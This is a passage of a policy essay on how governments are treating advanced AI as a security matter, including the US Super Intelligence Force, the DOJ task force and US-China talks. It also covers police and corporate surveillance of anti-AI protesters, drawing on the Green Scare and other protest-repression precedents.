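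Nuclear arms control also suggests that governments can limit a dangerous technology without putting humanity first. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, conclude that nobody has yet succeeded in getting nuclear weapons or climate change treated as threats to all of humanity in this sense. Washington and Moscow limited their missiles anyway, each for its own security. According to Critical Legal Thinking, some critics of Buzan and Wæver argue that the climate crisis is bad enough to deserve emergency treatment. People who expect extinction from AI could say the same with more reason.

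But the missile limits came 23 years after the first Soviet atomic test, when both countries already had enormous arsenals. People who think the first superintelligence could be fatal need a limit before anyone builds it. Limits on AI would also be harder to verify, because satellites can count missile silos but can't show what software a data center is running. The security experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

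Exceptional powers are still dangerous when they are meant to protect all of humanity. An agency able to stop dangerous computing anywhere in the world could use that power for many other purposes. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, asks whether security for all of humanity would protect people or only make power global. *Democratising Risk* criticizes a way of thinking about existential risk that can justify exceptional actions to prevent it.

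Governments may do better to treat AI like other dangerous industries. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) classes advanced AI as "security-critical", along with aviation, civilian nuclear power and some biological research. It proposes a legal duty to report incidents after a model's release, so that a government agency can respond quickly. This approach needn't mean secrecy, since aviation crash investigators publish their findings and airlines everywhere learn from them.

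### The new security bodies in Washington

On October 4, 2026, five days after the White House accord with AI companies, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders run the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and engineering, and the government's personnel office, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Trump said its job was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", his name for AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton's view, from the Wall Street Journal, that "the risk of not being first is high".

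Those two statements are the plainest examples of treating AI risk as a national security threat, but the Force's tasks are milder. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and it will consult consumers and religious groups. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also examine how companies report AI breaches and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

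The Justice Department followed in November with its own task force, which includes the FBI and the National Security Division. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the founding memo focuses on misuse of AI by foreign states and criminals, and calls for proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memo treats AI as an American asset to protect from outsiders.

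Under the original theory, this isn't yet securitization, because neither body has announced emergency powers or put private AI research under secrecy rules. Some scholars in *'Securitization' revisited* reject the theory's sharp line between normal and exceptional politics and study everyday practices instead. On their view, choosing an intelligence chief matters even if he uses only existing powers, because his agencies are used to thinking about rivals and secrets.

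Companies imposed the restrictions on the strongest models. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI said in September that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported. These limits keep dangerous tools from criminals, but they also let fewer independent researchers study the models. A government that took over the list of approved users could exclude its critics, and that would be much closer to classification.

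### The talks with Beijing

In late September, between OpenAI's second pause and the creation of the Force, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that each side would be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release. A warning channel is a modest step, but it could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack.

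The clearest result by December came from the two leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This commitment is broader than the one Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which was to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the new commitment. Without a text, either government can later say that it agreed to less.

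Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The US kept its controls on chip sales to China, with some licensed exceptions. Before the trip, Bessent had warned in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* against illusions about the two countries' differences. The agreement covers how armies use AI and what to do after an accident, but does nothing to slow the development of more powerful systems.

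Still, within about ten days the Trump administration both set up a security body to win the race and opened talks with its main rival. The choice between humanity and the nation is therefore less absolute than Sears suggests, at least for measures that don't require either side to give up its lead.

### Advocates, incidents or competition

Competition with China best explains the Force's purpose, since Trump and Clayton both said so. AI incidents probably explain more of the timing. Mint reports that Trump promised a task force about a month before he created one, soon after METR and OpenAI published their reports on the Hugging Face break-in. The breach reporting review and the incident channel with China also respond to that kind of event. With an election approaching, voters' distrust of AI gave him another reason to act.

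Advocates' influence is harder to find. Amodei had called for global cooperation two weeks before the dialogue, so company leaders may have helped bring it about, and years of warnings had made loss of control a familiar idea. But nothing in these measures resembles a pause or a treaty, and no official cited a protest or the firebombing of Altman's home as a reason for them. If activists had pushed Washington toward secrecy, officials would probably have used the extinction warning to justify the Force, but they cited American leadership instead.

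A member of Congress has also taken up the radical demand, citing an industry insider. On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay doubting that people could keep control of a far smarter AI. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, reposted it and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Wang had co-written *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper about rivalry between states, which suggests that some people do move from seeing AI as a national security threat to worrying that humans will lose control of it.

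### Reading a demand as a defense official would

Before making a drastic demand, its supporters should ask what an official who believed only the claim about AI's power would do. If the official would try to build it faster, supporters need to explain early in the text why the winner of that race would lose control too. A demand is also safer if it applies the same inspections to American and Chinese laboratories, and if a named civilian agency could carry out most of it.

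The most telling sign of harm would be an official quoting an extinction warning to support a national AI project. Other signs would be governments classifying safety research, evaluators needing security clearance to test a model, and civilian regulators being removed from bodies such as the Force. A written agreement between the United States and China, or a real incident that one of them reports to the other, would be good evidence that the warnings were leading toward restraint instead. The Force's report, due in February, will show whether loss of control gets its own recommendations or is only mentioned alongside foreign theft.

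## Surveillance and repression of AI protest

A government that sees AI as a national asset may come to see AI's opponents as a threat. American police and intelligence offices now watch for "anti-tech" extremists, and AI companies do their own monitoring. Critics of extreme measures fear that a few attacks will give the authorities a reason to treat everyone who opposes AI as a suspect. This happened to the animal rights and environmental movements in the 2000s.

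### The Green Scare

In the 1990s, activists using the names Animal Liberation Front and Earth Liberation Front burned buildings and broke into farms and laboratories. Their attacks had not killed anyone by 2005, when John Lewis, an FBI official, told a Senate committee that such activists were the country's leading domestic terrorism threat and had claimed responsibility for more than 1,200 crimes since 1990.

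The FBI began arresting a group of the arsonists in December 2005, and in 2007 a judge in Oregon sentenced ten of them to about three to 13 years. Few people object to prosecuting arson, but the government also charged people who had set no fires. In March 2006 a New Jersey jury convicted six organizers of a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals. They had run a website that published employees' home addresses and celebrated illegal acts by others. They received sentences of one to six years.

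Congress then strengthened the law used against them. The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of November 2006 covers anyone who sets out to damage or interfere with a business that uses animals and, in doing so, intentionally destroys property or makes a person reasonably fear death or serious injury. It also protects companies that do business with such a business. Penalties rise with the economic damage, which includes lost profits, so someone who hurts nobody can face up to 20 years in prison if the damage exceeds $1 million. The act exempts peaceful picketing and lawful boycotts.

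These exemptions didn't reassure everyone. In 2009 prosecutors used the act against four Californians, largely over chalked slogans, flyers and noisy protests outside researchers' homes. A judge dismissed the charges in 2010 because the indictment didn't specify what each of them had done. Five other activists sued, saying the act had scared them out of lawful protest. An appeals court rejected their case in 2014 because they faced no real prospect of prosecution, so the act may have deterred people it didn't cover.

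The FBI also investigated lawful organizations, including Greenpeace and People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. In 2010, the Justice Department's inspector general found no sign that agents had picked the groups for their views. But agents had opened some cases on weak evidence and kept some open too long. They had also classified nonviolent civil disobedience as terrorism, which put some activists on watchlists. Activists called the period the Green Scare, after the Red Scares over communism.

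### What the "anti-tech" documents contain

On May 26, 2026, WIRED reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and fusion centers, which are offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. The label "anti-tech violent extremism" had begun appearing in these documents. WIRED did not find the term in any public FBI or DHS report on extremism, according to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into*.

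Some of the behavior analysts want reported is ordinary. A center in Northern Virginia listed "observation" and "photography" of data centers as suspicious, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* adds attending demonstrations to the list. Several fusion centers tracked town halls and budget meetings where residents complained about data centers. Someone planning an attack might well photograph a data center first, but so might a local reporter or a neighbor who objects to the noise.

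The evidence of a threat combines real crimes and guesses. Analysts in New York predicted that the "chaotic atmosphere" AI might create over the next five years could lead to mass protests, unrest and extremist violence. They also cited the prosecution of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI that investigators have linked to several killings. This case has the closest connection to the AI safety cause because the group grew out of San Francisco Bay Area circles where many people worry about extinction. The dead include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, but no one who built AI.

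The best-documented example is the Philadelphia bulletin that Sledge and Biddle obtained. Police analysts wrote in the bulletin, issued in December 2025, that violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, but conceded "a lack of specific information on plans" to attack any in the area. Their evidence included an anonymous post on an anarchist blog, references to a war against machines in the science fiction novel *Dune*, and a meme about feeling obliged to sabotage data centers. More worryingly, commenters on the meme had discussed a proposed Amazon site as a possible target, and the analysts said that others online had discussed methods of attack.

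The analysts also listed signs that the threat was growing, including small acts of vandalism but also calls for a boycott, "disruptive First Amendment activity" and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills". Sledge and Biddle cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having a data center nearby. With that much opposition, complaints about electricity bills can't help police identify the few people who might attack a data center.

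Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, accused the analysts of lumping protected speech with the most extreme scenarios they could imagine. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund told WIRED that suspicious activity reports are unreliable and let officers "inject their own biases". The Philadelphia police replied that such assessments are meant to keep officers informed and don't treat lawful speech as criminal. The FBI said it investigates people who commit or intend to commit violence and crimes.

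Neither reply settles whether lawful critics were harmed, and so far the documents show more monitoring than punishment. Police have reportedly arrested people at public meetings about data centers in California and New Jersey, but Computing doesn't connect the arrests to the bulletins. The evidence also comes from fewer sources than the number of articles suggests. Computing, Gizmodo and Android Authority all relied on Daniel Boguslaw's story in WIRED. Boguslaw also wrote The American Prospect's investigations of AI companies and clearly disapproves of the monitoring. Sledge and Biddle are a separate source, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered the bulletin they published.

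### How Anthropic watches protesters

Companies have more immediate reasons to watch protesters, because their staff have received threats. On April 15, 2026, five days after the firebombing at Sam Altman's home, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed". He said he had come to warn someone. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times and based on police records, describes two more threats to Anthropic. A man who had applied for a job at the company under a fake name, and accused it of stealing his work, allegedly posted a gruesome threat against employees' children. An Oklahoma man said he would bring a pistol to the company's office because he couldn't get a refund. None of the three men is known to have had ties to the AI safety cause.

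In September 2026 Boguslaw reported that Anthropic was tracking activists as well as threats. In a 2025 podcast, a security manager said an alert from Samdesk, a company that detects risks in online data, warned his team an hour ahead that a protest would start early. The team sent a visiting executive through a hotel's service entrance. In August 2026 Anthropic advertised for an intelligence specialist to investigate threats, and the advertisement listed "activism" between crime and spying by foreign states.

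Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach. The term doesn't appear in the statements he quotes from Anthropic staff, but one manager said he wanted to move from reacting to incidents to "predictive and preventative threat engagement". Anthropic didn't answer Boguslaw's request for comment. In July, a spokesman had told the Journal that the company tracks "concerning behavior" through a "person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. He said several people whom Anthropic reported to the police were already on its list.

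Avoiding a crowd and keeping a file on a man who threatens to bring a gun are ordinary security measures. Keeping a file on someone whose only known act is organizing a lawful march would go beyond that. The advertisement makes such a file possible but doesn't show that anyone has kept one.

A company can involve the police on thin evidence. Anthropic, for example, reported a man who had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights". According to Boguslaw, the company refused to show officers the messages, citing internal policy. The man told The San Francisco Standard that he was joking, and police did not arrest or charge him. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* quotes Eric Goldman, a law professor, who has some sympathy for the company because it could be liable if it stayed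 silent and someone died. He also expects AI companies to report more harmless people as public hatred of the companies grows.

Other firms profit from this fear. Boguslaw (2026) found that RANE, a corporate intelligence company, had offered a federal energy regulator a report on "anti-technology sector sentiment" in March 2025. Liferaft, which scans social media for large companies, told the Journal that digital threats against AI executives and data centers rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then fell somewhat in June. The increase may well be real, since the attack on Altman's home happened in the middle of that period, but such numbers also help Liferaft sell its monitoring.

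### Legal tools for a crackdown

The US government already has most of the powers it would need to surveil and repress AI protest. On September 25, 2025, two weeks after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7). It directs the Justice Department and other agencies to investigate and prosecute political violence, with a focus on groups tied to views such as "anti-Americanism" and "anti-capitalism". It assigns much of the work to about 200 FBI-led task forces, many staffed by local police.

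Supporters of NSPM-7 can point out that its stated target is violence. In Common Dreams' *Marking One Year of NSPM-7, Rights Advocates Call On Congress*, Chip Gibbons of the campaign group Defending Rights & Dissent says he thinks agents will have to guess which opinions count. FBI agents can also open an "assessment", the bureau's lowest level of inquiry, without any factual basis for suspecting a crime, and can send an informant into a group at that stage.

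NSPM-7 is a presidential memorandum, so it can't create a crime, and the United States has no general federal offense of domestic terrorism. Federal law defines the term as a crime dangerous to human life that appears intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. Blocking a company's door would not normally meet that definition. But prosecutors can bring other charges, and Melinda Haas, in an article on Techdirt's *domestic terrorism* page, describes NSPM-7 as the legal engine behind a wave of terrorism prosecutions of left-wing protesters.

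Saboteurs also risk longer prison terms under the terrorism enhancement, a sentencing rule that sharply raises the recommended sentence if a judge finds that certain crimes, including arson, were calculated to influence the government by intimidation or coercion. Jessica Reznicek damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline while it was under construction. Her recommended range would have been roughly three to four years, but the enhancement raised it to between 17.5 and 20. The judge gave her eight years in 2021, and an appeals court let the sentence stand.

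More than a dozen states have raised the penalties for trespassing near "critical infrastructure", mostly in response to pipeline protests. Oklahoma's 2017 law allows up to ten years in prison for damaging such a site, and an organization that conspires with the offender can be fined ten times as much. Whether these laws cover AI data centers depends on which sites each state lists.

Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that AI industry groups have spent months lobbying for a similar federal label, "critical infrastructure," which would expand the exchange of information about citizens between AI companies and federal law enforcement. Americans for Responsible Innovation supports such a designation. Boguslaw's September article counts the group among AI's boosters, but it campaigns for AI safeguards. A moderate group may want to protect AI systems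 from hackers and foreign spies and still end up helping to build a system that police use against its radical allies.

A recent case from outside AI shows how far federal agents can go in monitoring activists. In Minnesota, undercover DHS agents attended meetings of people who opposed immigration raids and joined their encrypted chats, according to FIRE's *This federal case against Minnesota protesters is worth watching* (2026). At a church meeting in February 2026, one agent recorded license plates, and DHS used the plates to compile files on the car owners' families and jobs. A defense lawyer says the car owners did nothing but speak. The government has charged 15 activists, some over alleged violence. One is charged with interstate stalking, which prosecutors also used against the Huntingdon campaigners.

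### How much the radicals caused

The dates count against blaming the AI safety cause's radicals for most of this.

| When | Step | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 2024 | Anthropic steers an executive around a protest | A crowd in the way |
| March 2025 | RANE offers its report on hostility to technology | Broad public anger, and a chance to sell |
| September 2025 | NSPM-7 | The assassination of Charlie Kirk |
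| December 2025 | Philadelphia bulletin | Angry posts and three planned data centers |
| Spring and summer 2026 | Anthropic reports threats to police and advertises for an intelligence specialist | Threats to staff, and probably the attack on Altman's home |

Only the last step came after the firebombing. The Philadelphia analysts wrote soon after Stop AI's blockade and the lockdown at OpenAI, but the posts they cited came from anarchists, white supremacists and people angry about local construction. In *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'*, Hedges introduces an interview with Boguslaw by attributing the new label to attacks on chief executives, protests against data centers and fear of losing jobs to AI, and doesn't mention extinction.

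Officials and politicians have also looked for reasons other than violence to be suspicious of protesters. *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026) reports that Republican lawmakers portrayed opposition to data centers as a Chinese influence campaign, even though Republicans lead 55% of that opposition. Fusion centers had earlier warned police about Black Lives Matter and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologized because the state had hired a private firm to report on groups including opponents of fracking. Given this history, police would probably have watched this movement even without violence.

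The radicals are to blame only for the surveillance they added. If a lawful AI safety group had a 50% chance of being monitored anyway, and the firebombing raised it to 60%, the attack would account for one in six cases of monitoring. The true figures are unknown. The firebombing probably accounts for a larger share of monitoring by company security than by the police, because companies react to threats against their own people. It probably also accounts for a larger share of the monitoring of AI safety groups than of data center opponents, since the man accused of the attack feared human extinction.

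But the same timeline makes the next attack more dangerous for lawful activists. When the animal rights attacks began, Congress had no special statute against them. It did not pass one until 1992 or strengthen it until 2006. An agent who wants to investigate an AI group today already has a memorandum, a label and a network for sharing reports. No crime has yet tied lawful groups to violence in the public's mind, but a second serious attack by someone who quotes an AI safety group could do so.

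### Whether repression weakens a movement or wins it sympathy

Repression can help a movement if the public sees it and thinks it unfair. Wasow found that newspapers kept writing about civil rights when police attacked peaceful marchers, but wrote about disorder instead when protesters were violent. This suggests that repression helps a movement only if the protesters look innocent.

The campaign against the Dakota Access pipeline at Standing Rock in 2016 largely met it. The pipeline company's security contractor, TigerSwan, compared the protesters to jihadists in internal reports that became public the next year. In November 2016 police sprayed protesters with water in freezing weather, which caused widespread outrage, and two weeks later the Obama administration withheld a permit the pipeline needed. Sympathy won the protesters only a brief delay, because Trump reversed that decision after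 taking office and oil was flowing by June 2017. States began passing their infrastructure laws, and the legal consequences continued into 2025, when a North Dakota jury ordered Greenpeace to pay the pipeline company more than $660 million over the protests, although Greenpeace said it had played only a small part. The judge later cut the award by about half.

Britain's treatment of Just Stop Oil is a test of how repression affects a disruptive but nonviolent group. In July 2024 a court sentenced five people to four or five years in prison for planning the M25 blockade of November 2022. An appeal reduced their terms, but the original sentences were among the longest ever given in Britain for nonviolent protest. In March 2025 the group announced that it would stop its disruptive actions. It said it had won because the new government had promised to end new oil and gas licenses, but the prison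 sentences probably contributed too. An AI group that planned a similar blockade in Britain would probably face similar sentences.

The American environmental movement survived harsh punishment. Arson by the Earth Liberation Front declined after prosecutions of its members, and in 2011 police arrested more than 1,200 people at peaceful sit-ins outside the White House against the Keystone XL pipeline. One reading is that the state suppressed the saboteurs and left room for mass civil disobedience. But lawful groups also lost time and money because of the prosecutions, and nobody can know how large the sit-ins would have been without them.

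Surveillance works differently from arrests because it mostly happens out of sight. It doesn't frighten or anger people who don't know about it, although police may still use what they collect. When a newspaper reveals it, some people become afraid and others become sympathetic. Suppose a movement has 2,000 regular participants and the news drives away 15% of them, or 300. If 500,000 people read the story, about one in 1,700 would have to join to make up the loss. That is possible, but a new sympathizer doesn't immediately replace an experienced organizer.

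Fear of surveillance can affect even private reading. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell abruptly after Edward Snowden revealed US government mass surveillance in June 2013. Those readers were only looking things up, so people deciding whether to attend a meeting may be even more cautious.

Surveillance could drive away people who are especially hard for the AI safety cause to replace. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens who need visas. The State Department, which issues them, is monitoring what Secretary of State Marco Rubio called "militant anti-tech and eco-terrorist movements", according to leaked documents that Boguslaw cites. Other researchers need security clearances or hope to work at the companies that keep the lists. The presence of these insiders at a protest makes its warning credible.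 Ordinary residents who oppose a data center have less to fear from a watchlist and a stronger local reason to keep protesting.

Repression might also push some people toward violence by convincing them that lawful protest is pointless. In South Africa, the government banned the African National Congress shortly before the party took up sabotage. Someone could therefore defend monitoring threats but oppose monitoring marches, because marches give frightened activists an alternative to violence.

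### What to check before and after

Organizers should find out who else could face charges for what they plan. The Huntingdon case shows why publishing the home addresses of AI company staff is a particularly bad idea. Someone may use them in an attack, and a prosecutor can then connect the publisher to the attacker. Organizers should also check whether state law treats the site as critical infrastructure and explain this plainly to participants, especially those who aren't citizens. A lawful fast or march carries much less legal risk, though police may still record it.

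The best evidence that an extreme act caused repression would be an official document that cites the act, such as a fusion center bulletin that lists PauseAI for the first time or a legislator's statement introducing an AI version of the Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act. Police were already monitoring data center opponents before the attack, so an increase in that monitoring would be weak evidence, but an increase that affected only AI safety groups would be much stronger. Advocates can look for such an increase by filing public records requests every few months, starting before any extreme act occurs.

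Groups can check whether repression is weakening the cause by comparing attendance by citizens and noncitizens at the same events, provided they ask about citizenship anonymously. If noncitizens stop coming while others don't, fear is the likely reason. New members who mention a crackdown when they join would be a sign that it won the cause sympathy.
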